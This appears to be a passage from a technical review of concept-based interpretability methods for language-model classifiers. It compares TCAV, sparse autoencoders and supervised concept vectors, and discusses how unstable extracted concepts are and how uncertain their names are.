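For TCAV, Marmello collected examples of concepts such as "comment", "PHP function declaration" and "path traversal" (an attack that reaches files outside the permitted folder). Because the texts differed in length, Marmello tried cutting them, padding them and averaging over tokens, with 30 runs for each concept. With cutting and padding, no concept passed a strict significance test. Some passed with averaging, but their scores varied a lot between runs. The tokens that reacted most to the "comment" vector included a full stop and a closing bracket, but none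 were part of a comment.

Much of the failure Marmello reports could come from the setup, so the conclusion that TCAV doesn't suit language is too general. Cutting and padding both make the vector depend on word positions, but a comment can appear anywhere in a program. The token check also used sensitivity, which measures whether a concept affects the class score, not whether the token contains the concept. A classifier may recognise comments without using them in the class score. Nejadgholi and colleagues avoided the length problem by using [CLS], and their scores for swear words matched the effect of adding those words to tweets.

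The autoencoders had between 768 and 24,576 directions. One direction responded clearly to the tokens of cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in a web page. Many others responded to a mixture of tokens. A direction that seemed to be about "throw" and "raise", two commands for reporting errors, also responded to "end" and "def". Another responded to the numbers from "01" to "08", but also to "boot", "echo" and "src".

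To test whether these directions mattered, Marmello deleted up to 50 of the tokens that each one responded to most. This changed more predictions than deleting random tokens did, and Marmello rates autoencoders as the most effective method in the thesis. However, the deletions test the importance of the tokens more than that of the directions. Removing "def" and "end" from a Ruby program would probably disrupt a classifier's predictions whatever the autoencoder had learned. The comparison also favored the autoencoders, since Marmello could pick the most promising of thousands of directions but had to use the TCAV concepts as chosen.

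Autoencoders have done less well in larger comparisons. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) cites negative results in which they did worse than linear probes. On *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses Google's Gemma 2 models, difference-in-means vectors were among the best at detecting a concept, and autoencoders weren't competitive at either detection or steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that autoencoders had steered poorly because of how the directions were chosen. A direction that responds to a concept in the input doesn't necessarily produce it in the output, and steering worked two to three times better when they selected directions by their effect on the output.

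Supervised vectors win these tests, as expected, because they are computed from labelled examples of the exact concept being tested, while the autoencoder is trained without any. For a concept that is already known, a difference in means takes less compute and usually works better. The benchmarks provide little evidence about how well either method finds a concept that nobody has thought of.

### Unstable lists and uncertain names

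Extracted concepts can change from one run to the next. Suppose the activations of two texts are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Non-negative factorisation can rebuild both exactly from the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), or from (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both pairs give zero squared error, so the result depends on the algorithm's starting point. Autoencoders have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that large autoencoders for a Llama model shared only about 30% of their directions when the random starting values differed.

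The names given to the concepts are even less certain. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs depend on the person interpreting the concepts. Yeh and colleagues describe concept 3 as discussing the plot without directly praising or criticising the film, but its most frequent word appears only 19 times in the 500 closest phrases, compared with 168 times for "worst" in concept 1.

Language models can name extracted concepts on a large scale, but Feldhus and Kopf report that the models' descriptions are often too broad and change with the prompt. In the best-known test, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and then predict each neuron's activations from the description alone. Only about 1,000 descriptions, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a high score doesn't prove that a description is accurate, because the predicting model may just be good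 at guessing patterns.

A person may also not care about the extracted concepts. A restaurant owner wants to know about the food, even if the classifier's largest concept is "never again". Extraction is particularly weak for rare concepts that matter a great deal when they occur. Suppose the name of a minority group decides the prediction in 1% of reviews. Ignoring it lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, so for a classifier with 90% accuracy, the other concepts could still reach a completeness of 0.975. A set as complete as the four IMDB concepts could therefore leave out the concept an auditor is looking for.

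### Using both kinds of concept together

One way to combine the two approaches is to start with hand-picked concepts, measure their completeness, and extract more concepts only if completeness is low. ConceptSHAP can then divide the completeness score among all the concepts. Another way is to use an autoencoder to clean a hand-made steering vector.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compares supervised concepts with those from autoencoders by looking at the cones their directions form. The cone of a set of directions contains every vector that can be made by adding non-negative multiples of them. For example, the cone of (1, 0) and (1, 1) contains their sum, (2, 1), but not (0, 1), because making (0, 1) would require subtracting (1, 0). If a hand-made vector for "food quality" lies inside the cone of the extracted directions, a combination of those directions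 can express the concept, even if no single one matches it.

A concept vector's position inside the cone is informative only if the cone is fairly narrow. Combinations of the three directions (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) with non-negative weights cover the whole plane, and an autoencoder with 12,288 directions for 768 activations may cover nearly everything. The number of directions needed to build the vector therefore matters. Needing only two or three would suggest that the network has something close to the human concept, while needing hundreds would not.

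An analyst can also check the interpretation of a discovered concept by training a CAV on hand-written examples. If concept 2 seems to be about grudging complaints, the analyst could write new sentences of that kind, such as "It doesn't even try to be funny", and matching sentences that make no complaint, then train a CAV to separate the two sets. If this CAV points in nearly the same direction as concept 2, "grudging complaints" is probably a good name for the concept. Otherwise, the network may have been responding to the words "not" and "even".
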